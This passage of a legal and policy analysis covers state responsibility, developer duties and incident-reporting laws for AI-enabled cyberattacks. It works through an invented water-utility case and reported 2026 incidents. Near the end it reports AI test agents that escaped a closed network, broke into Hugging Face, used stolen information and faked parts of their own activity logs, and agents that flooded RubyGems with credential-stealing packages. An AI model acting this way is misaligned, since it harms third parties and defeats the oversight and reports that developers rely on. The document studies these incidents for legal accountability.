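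France and the African Union hold that a state violates another's sovereignty as soon as it enters a network there without permission. Japan and most Western governments accept that sovereignty is a rule, but see a violation only when the intrusion causes physical damage or a loss of function, or interferes with inherently governmental work. Britain does not accept that such a rule exists yet and relies on the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. The United States has avoided a clear position.

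These views lead to different conclusions about the spies who copied more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. If they were Russian intelligence officers, the African Union would hold Russia responsible as soon as they got in. Japan would consider the theft unlawful only if it did something more, such as interfere with the authority's work. Britain would probably see no breach, because copying the records did not force a decision on anyone. The same disagreement would arise if a state was behind the probing of Siemens controllers in the United States, as long as the plants kept running normally.

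Kurosaki thinks that the law is moving towards the African Union's view and that AI will speed this up. Someone who steals a model's weights gains the capability itself, but the owner's computers still work, so a rule that requires damage would not cover the theft. Governments that restrict the export of weights for national security will find it hard to call their theft harmless. But Kurosaki concedes that customary law depends partly on the practice of the states most affected, not on a majority vote, and several of those states want to keep entering foreign networks themselves. By early 2026, 17 NATO allies had published national positions on how international law applies to cyberspace, according to ComplexDiscovery, so the disagreement is now public.

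The dispute hardly matters for C's pumps, because everyone who accepts the rule would agree that damage and illness breach it. It matters more for test accidents. If a British government test agent copied data from a company abroad, the company's government might well call it a breach of sovereignty, and Britain would answer that no such rule exists.

### When nobody planned what the agent did

Intent matters only where the particular rule requires it. The Commission's general position is that "only the act of a State" counts, so a state can break the ban on force or violate sovereignty by mistake. Unlawful intervention in another state's affairs does require intent, because it involves coercion, which implies a purpose.

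Suppose B's army sends an agent to disable a government network in C and so force C to change its foreign policy. The agent finds a connection nobody knew about and also stops the pumps of a water company in D. B has intervened in C's affairs even if no officer foresaw the agent's methods, because the test is B's purpose in using the agent. B was not trying to make D do anything, so it has not intervened in D's affairs, but it may still have violated D's sovereignty or used force against D, depending on the damage.

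Lawyers disagree about whether a state is responsible for harm that nobody could have foreseen. The Australian Army Research Centre would hold the state responsible even if the cause was a programming error or an unexpected interaction between the agent and its surroundings. Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity at Leeds Beckett University, proposed in March 2026 that responsibility should extend to the consequences a state could reasonably foresee. The two views are closer than they look, because Marques counts harm as foreseeable if the state did not test or supervise its agent adequately, and since the accidents of 2026 no government can claim to be surprised when an agent strays from its intended target.

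The articles excuse a state when an unforeseen event beyond its control makes it materially impossible to comply (force majeure). The excuse fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation, alone or together with other factors, or if the state had accepted the risk. A state that launched an agent it had hardly tested would find it difficult to rely on this excuse. Nayak and colleagues propose treaty wording that would add a defence for a state that kept its system under good human control but whose system acted outside its programmed limits. This defence would encourage better controls, but it could leave D without compensation when an agent exceeds those limits.

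### What C may do in response

The available responses differ most in what C has to prove first.

| Response | What C must show | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | Nothing | None |
| Retorsion: unfriendly but lawful acts, such as expelling diplomats and many sanctions | Nothing | C must keep its own obligations |
| Claim for reparation | A wrongful act by the other state | C must give notice of its claim |
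| Countermeasure | A wrongful act by the other state | No force; proportionate and temporary |
| Plea of necessity | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | It must be the only way, and must not seriously harm another state's essential interests |
| Self-defence | An armed attack, or on some views an imminent one | Necessary and proportionate force |

C can protest to both A and B on the first day, and it loses nothing if it is wrong about who was involved. Retorsion likewise carries no legal risk if C is mistaken. Kurosaki says such measures are often inadequate, and notes that sanctions and indictments penalize the attacker after the fact without protecting the target.

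If C can prove a wrongful act, it may demand that the responsible state stop and make full reparation. Reparation can mean restoring what was there before, paying for the damage or apologising. C might recover less if carelessness on its own side contributed to the damage, for example if the utility had left a known flaw open for a year. If several states share responsibility for the same act, C may claim against each, but it can't collect more in total than it lost. Collecting anything is hard, because an international court can hear the case only if the other state has consented to its jurisdiction.

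A countermeasure is an act that would normally break one of C's obligations, such as suspending part of a trade treaty or disabling a government server abroad. C may take it only against the state responsible, and only to make that state meet its obligations. The measure has to be commensurate with the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and C must end it once the state complies. Before acting, C must call on the state to comply, then announce the measure and offer to negotiate. In an emergency C may skip the announcement and the offer, but the articles contain no such exception for the call to comply. Britain has maintained since 2018 that a state need not always give notice before a cyber countermeasure.

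Suppose the criminals in B acted alone. C may not take countermeasures against A for their attack, because it was not A's act. But if A knew of the attack and did nothing, C could respond to that failure. For example, it might withhold a benefit that it owes A under a treaty until A orders the developer to close the accounts. The measure would have to be proportionate to A's failure. A might reply, as the United States probably would, that it had no binding duty to act. C would then be the only state that admits to not meeting an obligation. Kurosaki makes the same point about sovereignty: a government that denies sovereignty is a binding rule cannot cite a breach of that rule to justify countermeasures when a foreign spy enters its own networks.

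The plea of necessity requires neither attribution nor a wrongful act, so it is useful to C while C still does not know who is attacking. For example, the attackers might be working through a rented server in D, and C might be able to save its hospital's water supply by disabling that server remotely. C would have a case if D did not answer its calls, but not if the server's owner could disconnect the machine in ten minutes or the developer in A could stop the agent, because disabling the server would then not be the only way to protect the water supply. C also loses the plea if it contributed to the emergency. Even if the plea succeeds, C may still have to compensate the server's owner.

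Self-defence would probably not be available to C in the invented case. Even if the outage had killed many people, C would have to show that force was necessary when it could block the traffic or ask A to close the accounts. France also holds that self-defence requires an attack attributable to a state. Some governments, including Australia's, allow a state to act before an attack if it would otherwise lose its last chance to defend itself. This rule is dangerous when applied to malicious software found inside a power grid, because the operator can usually delete it.

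### Striking back at machine speed

C's engineers will see the attack coming from the last machine the attackers used. In the hypothetical case, the criminals are in B, the model runs in A and the commands may arrive from D. During the OpenAI accident, the agents took over an innocent customer's application on a cloud platform, so an address traced to that application would have pointed to the wrong party. Csernatoni and Pawlak, in a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, warn that it becomes much harder to trace who is behind an attack when machines act at scale for a small number of people.

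If C strikes at D because it honestly but wrongly believes D was responsible, it cannot defend the strike as a countermeasure, because the articles allow countermeasures only against the state that is responsible. C would then be a wrongdoer itself, and D might be entitled to take countermeasures against it.

An automatic system would make such errors faster than anyone could correct them. Suppose C's software correctly identified the responsible state 95% of the time, far better than anyone has demonstrated, and struck back after each of 100 intrusions. About five strikes would hit the wrong country. If a country hit by mistake had a similar system, it might treat C's strike as a new attack and strike back within seconds. Experts at a workshop described in the Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) expected fast attacks to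 push defenders towards automated responses, with little or no time to verify their effects.

The Australian Army Research Centre describes a hypothetical automated defence system called Chaos. Before using force in self-defence, Chaos would have to attribute the attack to a state both technically and legally, decide whether it was an armed attack, and rule out peaceful alternatives. Programmers can reduce some of these judgements to technical thresholds, but the rest depend on politics, such as current relations between the two governments. Countermeasures would be no easier to automate, because the software would also have to send the other government a demand and give it a chance to comply.

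C can still safely automate much of its response. Its software may block hostile traffic and disconnect the pumps from the internet without affecting anything abroad. Most governments would also let it trace the attack back through foreign machines, although France and Iran might object. If these steps keep the water running, C has time to call A, B and D before deciding whom to blame.

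## Does a developer itself owe anything to a foreign state?

International law places no general duty on a developer to protect a foreign state. If the company in A had ignored C's warnings for four days, A's government might have been responsible for allowing this, but the company would not have broken international law. But governments have agreed on what they expect of companies, and developers have made their own promises. Developers also have moral reasons to protect people abroad, though these reasons support some duties much better than others.

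### The rule and its exceptions

The main text on companies and human rights is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. According to its introduction, the principles create no new obligations under international law. Partnership on AI staff also note in Just Security that nobody can enforce companies' human rights commitments internationally.

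The best case for an exception concerns international crimes. According to the United Nations commentary, courts have mostly defined aiding such a crime as knowingly giving practical help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on it. If an army uses a rented model to shut down hospitals during a war, and an executive of the developer learns of this but keeps the service running, the executive might be guilty of aiding a war crime. The company might be guilty too, in countries that have written the Rome Statute (the treaty behind the International Criminal Court) into their own law and allow the prosecution of companies.

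One can argue that if international law applies to the executive, it should also apply to the company the executive runs. But a prosecutor in one of those countries would be applying national law, and a conviction would not show that the company owed anything to the victims' government. The exception also requires knowledge. It would not cover the invented case, in which a gang committed an ordinary crime through accounts opened under false names.

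A developer can owe a foreign government duties under a contract or under that government's own law, though neither kind of duty comes from international law. If C's health ministry pays for access to the model, it can insist that the developer keep to the contract. If the developer's agent enters computers in C without permission, the developer may have broken C's law against hacking.

### What governments expect of companies

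Under the Guiding Principles, every company should respect human rights wherever it operates. This responsibility goes beyond complying with national law and applies whether or not governments meet their own obligations. A developer therefore could not excuse a dangerous test by pointing out that A had no law against it.

The responsibility concerns people more than governments. The developer should respect the rights to life and health of the townspeople in C as much as those of its own neighbours. C's government benefits directly from only one part of the text, under which companies should not undermine a state's ability to meet its human rights obligations. The UN's example is weakening the integrity of the courts, but disabling a public hospital seems to fit too.

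Companies should also carry out corporate due diligence, a continuing process of assessing the harm they may do to people, acting on the findings, checking the results and reporting on them. What a company should do about a particular harm depends on how it was involved. The UN distinguishes three kinds of involvement, which might apply to a developer as follows.

| Involvement | Example | What the developer should do | Should it provide a remedy? |
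|---|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Its agent escapes from a test and stops the pumps | Stop the agent and prevent a repetition | Yes |
| Contributing to it | It ignores repeated signs that an account is attacking utilities | End its contribution and use its influence to reduce the remaining harm | Yes |
| Direct link through a business relationship | Criminals get past reasonable checks | Use its influence, for example by closing the account | No, though it may choose to help |

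Whether a company contributes to a harm or is only directly linked to it matters to victims, because a company with only a direct link need not provide a remedy. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, has tried to clarify the difference in its guidance for AI companies (OECD, 2026). Under the guidance, a company contributes if it substantially causes, facilitates or encourages someone else's harmful act. In one example, a company sells staff-monitoring software to an employer that has already paid a fine for unlawful union busting. The seller contributes to the resulting harm because it built in too few safeguards and the customer's record was a warning. If a university buys the same software for research and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller does not contribute.

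On this reasoning, a developer with sensible safeguards would probably have only a direct link to an attack by an unknown criminal. A developer that released a model after testers showed that its safeguards did not work would be closer to contributing to an attack. It could still argue that, unlike the monitoring software, its model was not designed for a harmful purpose.

The guidance deals with cyberattacks only indirectly. Its examples of high-risk uses include AI inside critical infrastructure, such as transport, but not AI that attacks it. Attacks fall under reasonably foreseeable misuse, a broader category that developers should also consider. *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, from the campaign network OECD Watch, criticises the guidance for leaving out many of AI's risks to people and the environment. The guidance is more helpful on priorities. A company that cannot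 deal with every risk at once should rank them by likelihood and severity, and severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it is reversible. The victims' nationality is not a criterion, so an attack on a foreign hospital should rank above a minor fraud at home.

The AI guidance builds on the OECD's general guidelines for multinational companies, and the OECD (2023) describes compliance with the current version as "voluntary and not legally enforceable". But the governments that have joined are bound to promote the guidelines and to set up a National Contact Point, an office that handles complaints about companies. If A has joined, residents of C could complain to A's office about the developer. The office could host talks, but the guidelines would not give the residents an enforceable right to compensation.

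### What developers have promised

The best-known joint pledge is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*. Sixteen companies, including some from China and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to it in May 2024, and more had joined by February 2025. According to the UK government, they promised accountable governance and public transparency, and agreed that in the extreme case they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently reduce. The pledge was voluntary, as Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported, and it gave C no power to decide whether a company had reduced the risks enough.

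Companies' own safety policies are more detailed. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July is a voluntary framework for making the benefits of its models outweigh their drawbacks "from the perspective of the world at large", so harm in C counts in principle. But the policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to humanity's existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and four days without water in one town would be far less severe.

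None of the policy's four capability thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. The policy does not mention any foreign government or commit Anthropic to notifying any government, including its own, of an accident. At most, Anthropic plans to share recommendations on novel chemical and biological threats with policymakers. Anthropic does act against cyberattacks in other ways, such as banning accounts and giving defenders early access to Mythos, but C cannot cite this policy as a promise that Anthropic will continue to do so.

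OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds for cyber capability. Under the framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, which matter more for test accidents because these can happen long before a release. OpenAI had placed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in, at the High threshold. In August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a later model, saying it wanted to be transparent with the public and with the safety and security communities. C's government would learn of the danger from such an announcement, but so would attackers.

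OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists cyber offence among its risk categories and covers external reporting of critical safety incidents. Regulation increasingly requires such reports.

Companies can change their promises. Anthropic had committed to reducing its models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It now commits to delaying highly capable models only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework too. The new rules may be stricter, but C has no say in them. Anthropic's policy allows it to publish a change as late as the day it takes effect.

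### Moral reasons to protect people abroad

The most familiar reason to think a developer owes something to a foreign state is that the developer creates the risk. People who create a danger should take care that it does not hurt others, and they owe people abroad the same care as people at home. This reason applies most clearly when an agent escapes from a test, and less clearly when a model adds little to what attackers can already download. However, Anthropic's policy commits the company to acknowledging significant risks from its models even when competitors' models make its own contribution relatively small.

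The developer also profits from the risk. It collects fees from customers around the world, including a few criminals, while the town in C bears some of the harm and gets none of the money. By itself, this is a weak reason to hold the developer responsible, since it would apply equally to whoever sold the criminals their laptops. It is more useful for deciding who should pay once there is another reason to hold the developer responsible.

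Sometimes only the developer knows about an attack, because it sees the evidence in its logs before the victim notices. The developer then has a strong reason to warn the victim, even if it did nothing wrong. That reason no longer applies once the victim has the information.

Finally, helping may cost the developer very little. Suppose the developer learns from its logs that attackers have targeted 200 foreign organisations, and each warning costs $500 to prepare and send. Warning them all would cost $100,000. If one in 20 would otherwise lose $1 million, and the warnings prevent a third of those losses, the organisations save about $3.3 million. Cost also limits the duty, because no one could fairly demand that one company pay to protect every poorly secured utility in the world.

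### Six possible duties

The soft law and the moral reasons support six duties: not to intrude, to test for harm before release, to watch for and stop misuse, to warn, to help defend, and to repair.

The duty not to intrude has the firmest basis. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should avoid causing harm through its own activities, which include omissions such as leaving a test network open. Morally, the ordinary rule against breaking into other people's property is enough to justify the duty. A developer owes this duty to C's ministries as well as to its hospitals and residents.

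A developer has a duty to test because it creates the risk and is often the only one able to measure it in time. The United Nations expects companies to assess possible harm to people before major decisions such as a product launch, and to consult those who might be harmed. A developer cannot consult every town with a water supply, but it could ask associations of utilities or foreign cyber agencies which systems worry them most. It should then test its model against those systems, because a model that fails against up-to-date American software may still be able to break into a 20-year-old controller in C.

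A developer that hosts its model can also watch for misuse and stop it. The OECD suggests flagging high-risk sales and investigating them before approving them. The moral case for monitoring and stopping misuse is strong because the company is still supplying the service and can easily withdraw it. But customers have a right to privacy, so the company should look for signs of an attack without reading more than it needs to. A developer that releases its model's weights openly can do none of this, so its duty to test the model beforehand is more demanding.

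The duty to warn has some support in soft law, though none of it was written for cyberattacks. Under the Guiding Principles, companies whose work poses severe risks should report formally on how they address them, without endangering the people concerned. The OECD expects companies to have a way to alert the "competent authorities" immediately to accidents that could seriously damage the environment or health, but it does not specify whether that includes foreign authorities. The moral case for warning is stronger, particularly when only the developer knows about an attack and an email would be enough to describe it. It is harder to say whom the developer should warn first.

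Soft law offers the least support for a duty to help with defence. The OECD encourages companies to build local capacity and transfer technology voluntarily, subject to export controls. Under the Guiding Principles, efforts to promote human rights are optional and do not make up for failing to respect them. Developers have volunteered some help. Anthropic committed $100 million to its programme for defenders, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) is a plan for "democratizing" AI-powered defence. The moral case for helping C is strong if the developer's own release puts C's systems at greater risk, because helping is then part of preventing harm the developer would otherwise cause. If the risk comes from someone else's model, help is closer to generosity, and the developer owes only what it can provide without much burden.

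The duty to repair applies to a company that caused or contributed to the harm. According to the United Nations, a remedy may be an apology, restoration of what the victims lost, compensation or a guarantee that the harm will not recur. A company should also give people a way to complain to it directly. After a test accident, the developer could send engineers to clean the affected systems and pay the victims' costs without waiting for a court. If criminals got past reasonable checks, the developer would not have to pay under the Guiding Principles, though it might still give the victims its logs.

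### Is the attacker the only one responsible?

A developer might argue that the criminals chose to stop the pumps, and that nobody blames the maker of a crowbar for a burglary. The OECD accepts part of this argument. It tells companies to act on harm linked to their products, but adds that it does not intend to shift responsibility away from whoever caused the harm.

Even if the criminals are fully to blame, others can also be at fault. A bank guard who sleeps through a robbery has done something wrong too. The crowbar comparison fails for hosted models because the developer keeps supplying the tool during the break-in and can see part of what the burglar does with it. It works better for open weights, but even a crowbar maker should check a new product for foreseeable dangers before selling it.

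The objection therefore does not remove the duties to test, to watch for misuse and to warn. It limits the duty to repair, since the developer should pay only for its own contribution. It does not affect help with defence, which does not depend on blame. The objection does not apply after a test accident, because there is no criminal to blame.

### Should a company answer only to its own government?

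One view is that a developer should follow A's law and leave C's complaints to diplomats, because it cannot obey every government. A's government can also weigh things the developer cannot, such as an intelligence operation that a warning to C would expose.

The OECD also puts domestic law first. Where that law conflicts with the OECD's guidelines, a company should follow the guidelines as far as it legally can. In most cases there is no conflict. A is unlikely to forbid its developers from sealing their test networks or closing a criminal's account, so the duties not to intrude, to test and to stop misuse still apply. They also apply if A's law does not mention foreigners.

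A can more easily block the duties to warn and to help defend. If A classifies information about a flaw or bans the export of a model, the company must comply. The company could still ask A to warn C, or help the manufacturer prepare a repair that reaches everyone. Sanctions could block a payment to victims, but the company could still keep its records so that it could pay later.

The objection does defeat the stronger claim that the developer's moral duty to people in C is enough to give C's government authority over a company outside its jurisdiction.

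### What if the affected state is hostile?

Suppose C's intelligence service attacks hospitals in A. If the developer tells C about an unrepaired flaw or gives it a powerful model for defence, C may use that help to attack A. It seems perverse to say that a company must arm a government that threatens the company's own country.

But the people at risk in C are mostly patients and water customers who had no part in those attacks. Their government's conduct does not cancel their rights, so the duty not to break into their hospital still applies in full. The duties to test and to stop criminals also remain, and fulfilling them gives C's government nothing it could use as a weapon.

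Whether a developer should send a warning depends largely on what the warning would reveal. It can tell a hospital that criminals have stolen a particular password without revealing anything useful for attacking A. It should be much more careful with details of an unrepaired flaw in systems that both countries use, and it may be right to wait until everyone can install the repair. The developer mostly has no duty to help defend a hostile state. It may refuse to give that state its model, but it should not try to keep finished repairs from the state's hospitals. If it has to compensate anyone, it can look for a lawful way to pay the victims directly instead of their government.

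The company also needs good evidence that a state is hostile. Otherwise it could use the label to avoid helping any country that is poor or buys from a competitor.

### Can private firms run foreign policy?

When Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, it alone decided which organisations would get a powerful tool for finding software flaws. An article in the magazine UN Today objects that around 40 technology firms and selected institutions got access without any government mandate or international oversight. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* considers the decision reasonable but warns that "relief is not the same as security", because the next company might choose differently and no government could have stopped Anthropic if it had. The OECD tells companies to abstain from improper involvement in political activities.

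This criticism applies most strongly to the duty to help defend. If a defensive model is too scarce or too dangerous to give to everyone, the company has to choose which countries get it. Its choice may affect which of them can withstand an attack, and nobody elected it to decide that. Choosing which government to warn first raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The criticism does not affect the duties of restraint, because a company needs no mandate to keep its agents out of foreign networks, test its products, close a criminal's account or pay for damage it caused.

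Whether a developer releases a model to everyone, to no one or only at home, its choice changes how safe other countries are, so it cannot stay out of foreign policy by doing nothing. It would do better to limit its own discretion. It could publish its criteria for access, base them on the danger to people's lives and on how many other countries depend on a system, and defer to a legitimate public body that is prepared to decide. It should not wait for such a body when an attack is under way and a phone call could stop it.

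Just Security's article proposes that governments should have the power to pause a dangerous release. That would make developers more accountable at home but would not by itself solve C's problem. People in C can't vote in A, so A's legislature might put its own people first as readily as a company's board would. A could reduce this danger by requiring regulators to weigh harm abroad or by giving affected states a say in the decision.

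## Which regulators can make a developer assess and report risks to people abroad?

Legislatures other than A's can also set rules for the developer. By December 2026 the European Union, California and South Korea had laws in force that require developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks, and New York's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws expressly requires anyone to tell a foreign government about an incident. They differ on whether an injury in C counts and on how serious it must be before the developer has to report it.

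### Whose harm counts

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", which the Act defines by their impact on the EU's own market. On a strict reading, a developer could assess the danger to the port of Rotterdam and leave out the danger to C's waterworks.

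The Act's rule on incidents is wider. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the AI law research institute LawAI, lists what makes an incident "serious": a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This wording doesn't limit deaths and injuries to people in the EU, so the developer would probably have to report deaths in C. It is less clear whether the developer would have to report an attack that only stopped C's pumps, because the Act takes its definition of critical infrastructure from a directive written for EU member states, and an outage that engineers repair in four days is hard to call irreversible.

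Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which includes cyberattacks among the risks they must address. Signatories, including OpenAI, agree to report serious incidents involving their models. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

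California's SB 53 is more favorable to people abroad in one respect, because its definition of "catastrophic risk" does not require the people or property harmed to be in California. The definition, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Californian courts usually presume that state law does not govern conduct elsewhere. That presumption should be a minor obstacle when the developer works in San Francisco, because SB 53 regulates what the developer tests, publishes and reports.

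The difficulty with C is that the harm must be very large and of the right kind. A cyberattack counts towards catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". In the invented case, the criminals chose the target and decided to shut down the pumps, so the developer would probably have nothing to report even if the attack had killed 60 people. If the developer's own agent had escaped from a test and stopped the pumps, the developer would have to report it even if only one resident fell sick, because C requires reports of any loss of control that causes bodily injury. The thefts and scouting that make up most of the recorded misuse would not normally qualify.

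California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the US federal government. If an American agency used a model to attack a foreign network and harmed a hospital, the developer could argue that it had no duty to assess or report that harm. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal body.

California's attorney general can sue a large developer (one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) that does not comply with its own safety framework. C benefits when the framework contains strict tests for hacking ability, but C has no part in writing the framework and cannot sue under it.

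New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses nearly the same definitions as California's law, according to the law firm Davis Polk, but sets a much shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. Under the wording published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore can't extend the deadline by waiting to reach a conclusion. The state's financial regulator receives the reports and may pass them to "other governmental entities". California's law lists only state and federal recipients, so New York's wording leaves more room for telling a foreign government, though nobody has yet used it to do so.

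South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or users in Korea. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, maintain a system for handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The clause on foreign conduct determines which companies the law covers, but it doesn't establish whether they must consider harm outside Korea.

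| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | South Korea: AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | January 2026 |
| Training threshold (operations) | Presumed above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 | At least 10^26, plus other criteria |
| What triggers a report | Serious incident | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | No separate trigger; results of risk management |
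| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None in the Act for incidents |
| Who receives it | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Does harm abroad count? | Doubtful for assessments; probably for deaths and injuries | Yes, on its wording | Probably, as in California | Unclear |
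| Is a foreign authority told? | Permitted under a confidentiality agreement | Not among the listed recipients | Possibly | No provision |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

A developer with $50 billion in yearly turnover could owe the EU a fine of $1.5 billion. California's maximum fine for a single violation is $1 million, so the threat of bad publicity probably matters more there than the fine.

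People in C can benefit from an assessment that was never meant for them, because a developer usually tests a model once for all its markets. If the EU makes the developer seal its test network, that protects C too. The benefit is smaller where C's systems differ from Europe's. But a report to EU or California authorities helps C only if someone there forwards it.

### Rules that come with access to a market

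The EU can bind a Californian developer because the AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer from outside the EU must appoint a representative there, and the European Commission can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from sale. New York also uses access to its market as leverage. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*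 (2026).

This leverage lasts only while the company wants EU customers. If it stops offering a model in the EU, the Act's duties for that model largely stop applying. The Commission could still pursue violations from when the model was on sale, but it might collect little if the company had moved its assets out of the EU.

If the company left the market, criminals elsewhere could still pay to use its model to attack a hospital in Marseille, while the hospital's own engineers would have lost access to the model.

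C could pass a law like the EU's, but a developer would have less to lose by leaving C. Suppose that complying with a national AI law costs a developer $20 million a year, and that it earns $2 billion a year in the EU and $3 million in C. It would comply in the EU and leave C. C would do better to ask for something that costs the developer almost nothing, such as a copy of the risk assessment it already writes for the EU and any incident report that concerns systems in C. The developer might then have little reason to leave.

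### Did American state law require a report on the July accident?

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is a good test of these laws because it was serious, happened during a developer's own evaluation and caused no physical injury. Arnold and Llerena (2026) concluded in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Lawfare, 24 July) that state law arguably did not require OpenAI to report it. They considered the laws of California, New York and Illinois, which define a critical safety incident identically. Only California's was in force at the time.

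That definition covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, loss of control and theft of or tampering with a model's weights, count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The third is catastrophic harm that has actually happened, and the fourth is a model deceiving its developer. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and the losses were far below $1 billion, so only the fourth could apply.

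An incident must meet three conditions to fall into that category. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. It must have done so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. And the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Arnold and Llerena thought the condition about evaluations was arguably met, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on a closed network, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They were less sure about deception. The agents had bypassed restrictions and used stolen information, but on another reading they had just used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they had done. Arnold and Llerena considered increased catastrophic risk the hardest to show,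 because an intrusion with limited losses falls far short of mass injury.

Later evidence strengthens the case for a duty to report. Mission Local reported that METR's investigation found the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to describe as merely solving the task. Whether the incident meets the condition about catastrophic risk is still open to argument. Hundreds of agents cooperating to break into a company look more dangerous than most people expected in June, but the developer makes the first judgment and has a strong incentive to rate the risk low. SB 53 also covers only incidents that involve models above its computing threshold, and LawAI notes that public data does not confirm whether the internal model mainly responsible was above it.

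None of this depends on where Hugging Face is. If the agents had broken into a Brazilian university, how California law applied would have been just as uncertain, and Brazil's government would have had no right to see the report.

A report might not have contained much anyway. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena list what a regulator would want to know, including how hard the test network was to escape, how long the developer took to notice, whether there had been earlier signs, and how quickly it told the victims. OpenAI later published much of this voluntarily, but a less cooperative company could have filed only brief answers on the four items California asks for.

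### Did EU law require a report?

OpenAI did tell the European AI Office about the accident. LawAI warns against concluding that the Act clearly obliged it to.

Nobody died, and Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, so the only plausible ground in the Act's definition is serious harm to property. But "property" there appears to mean physical objects. California defines property to include intangible things, so wiped data could count under its law but not under the EU Act. The EU drafters wrote their definition for AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not revise it when they added rules for general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT.

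The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model as serious incidents. The examples include a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers from this that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The Code of Practice supports that reading, since signatories agree to report when their model's involvement led directly or indirectly to a serious breach. Neither text binds the courts, but only the Commission enforces these rules, so a developer that ignores its interpretation runs a real risk of enforcement.

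It is also uncertain whether the Act covered the models. It essentially applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the internal model that did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released it on 9 July, after the incident had begun but before the agents compromised Hugging Face. LawAI argues that once the Act applied to the incident because of Sol, the report had to cover the unreleased model too. If the Act is read narrowly, an accident that involved only unreleased models would not have to be reported.

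At the time, the Commission could not have fined OpenAI for not reporting, because its enforcement powers over these developers began only on 2 August 2026, as the law firm HSF Kramer points out.

Two other incidents suggest that the July report was partly luck. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. In June an Australian government health portal was breached, and OpenAI has not said whether it reported that incident. Australia's position is close to C's, as it is neither the home state nor an EU member. Even if the AI Office had received a full report, the Act would not have required it to share the confidential parts with Australian regulators, and would have allowed it to do so only if the two sides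 had a confidentiality agreement.

### Proposals to widen the duty

California is the most likely to change its law soon. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, two years after vetoing a tougher bill (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Scott Wiener, the legislator behind the vetoed bill, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the Hugging Face accident.

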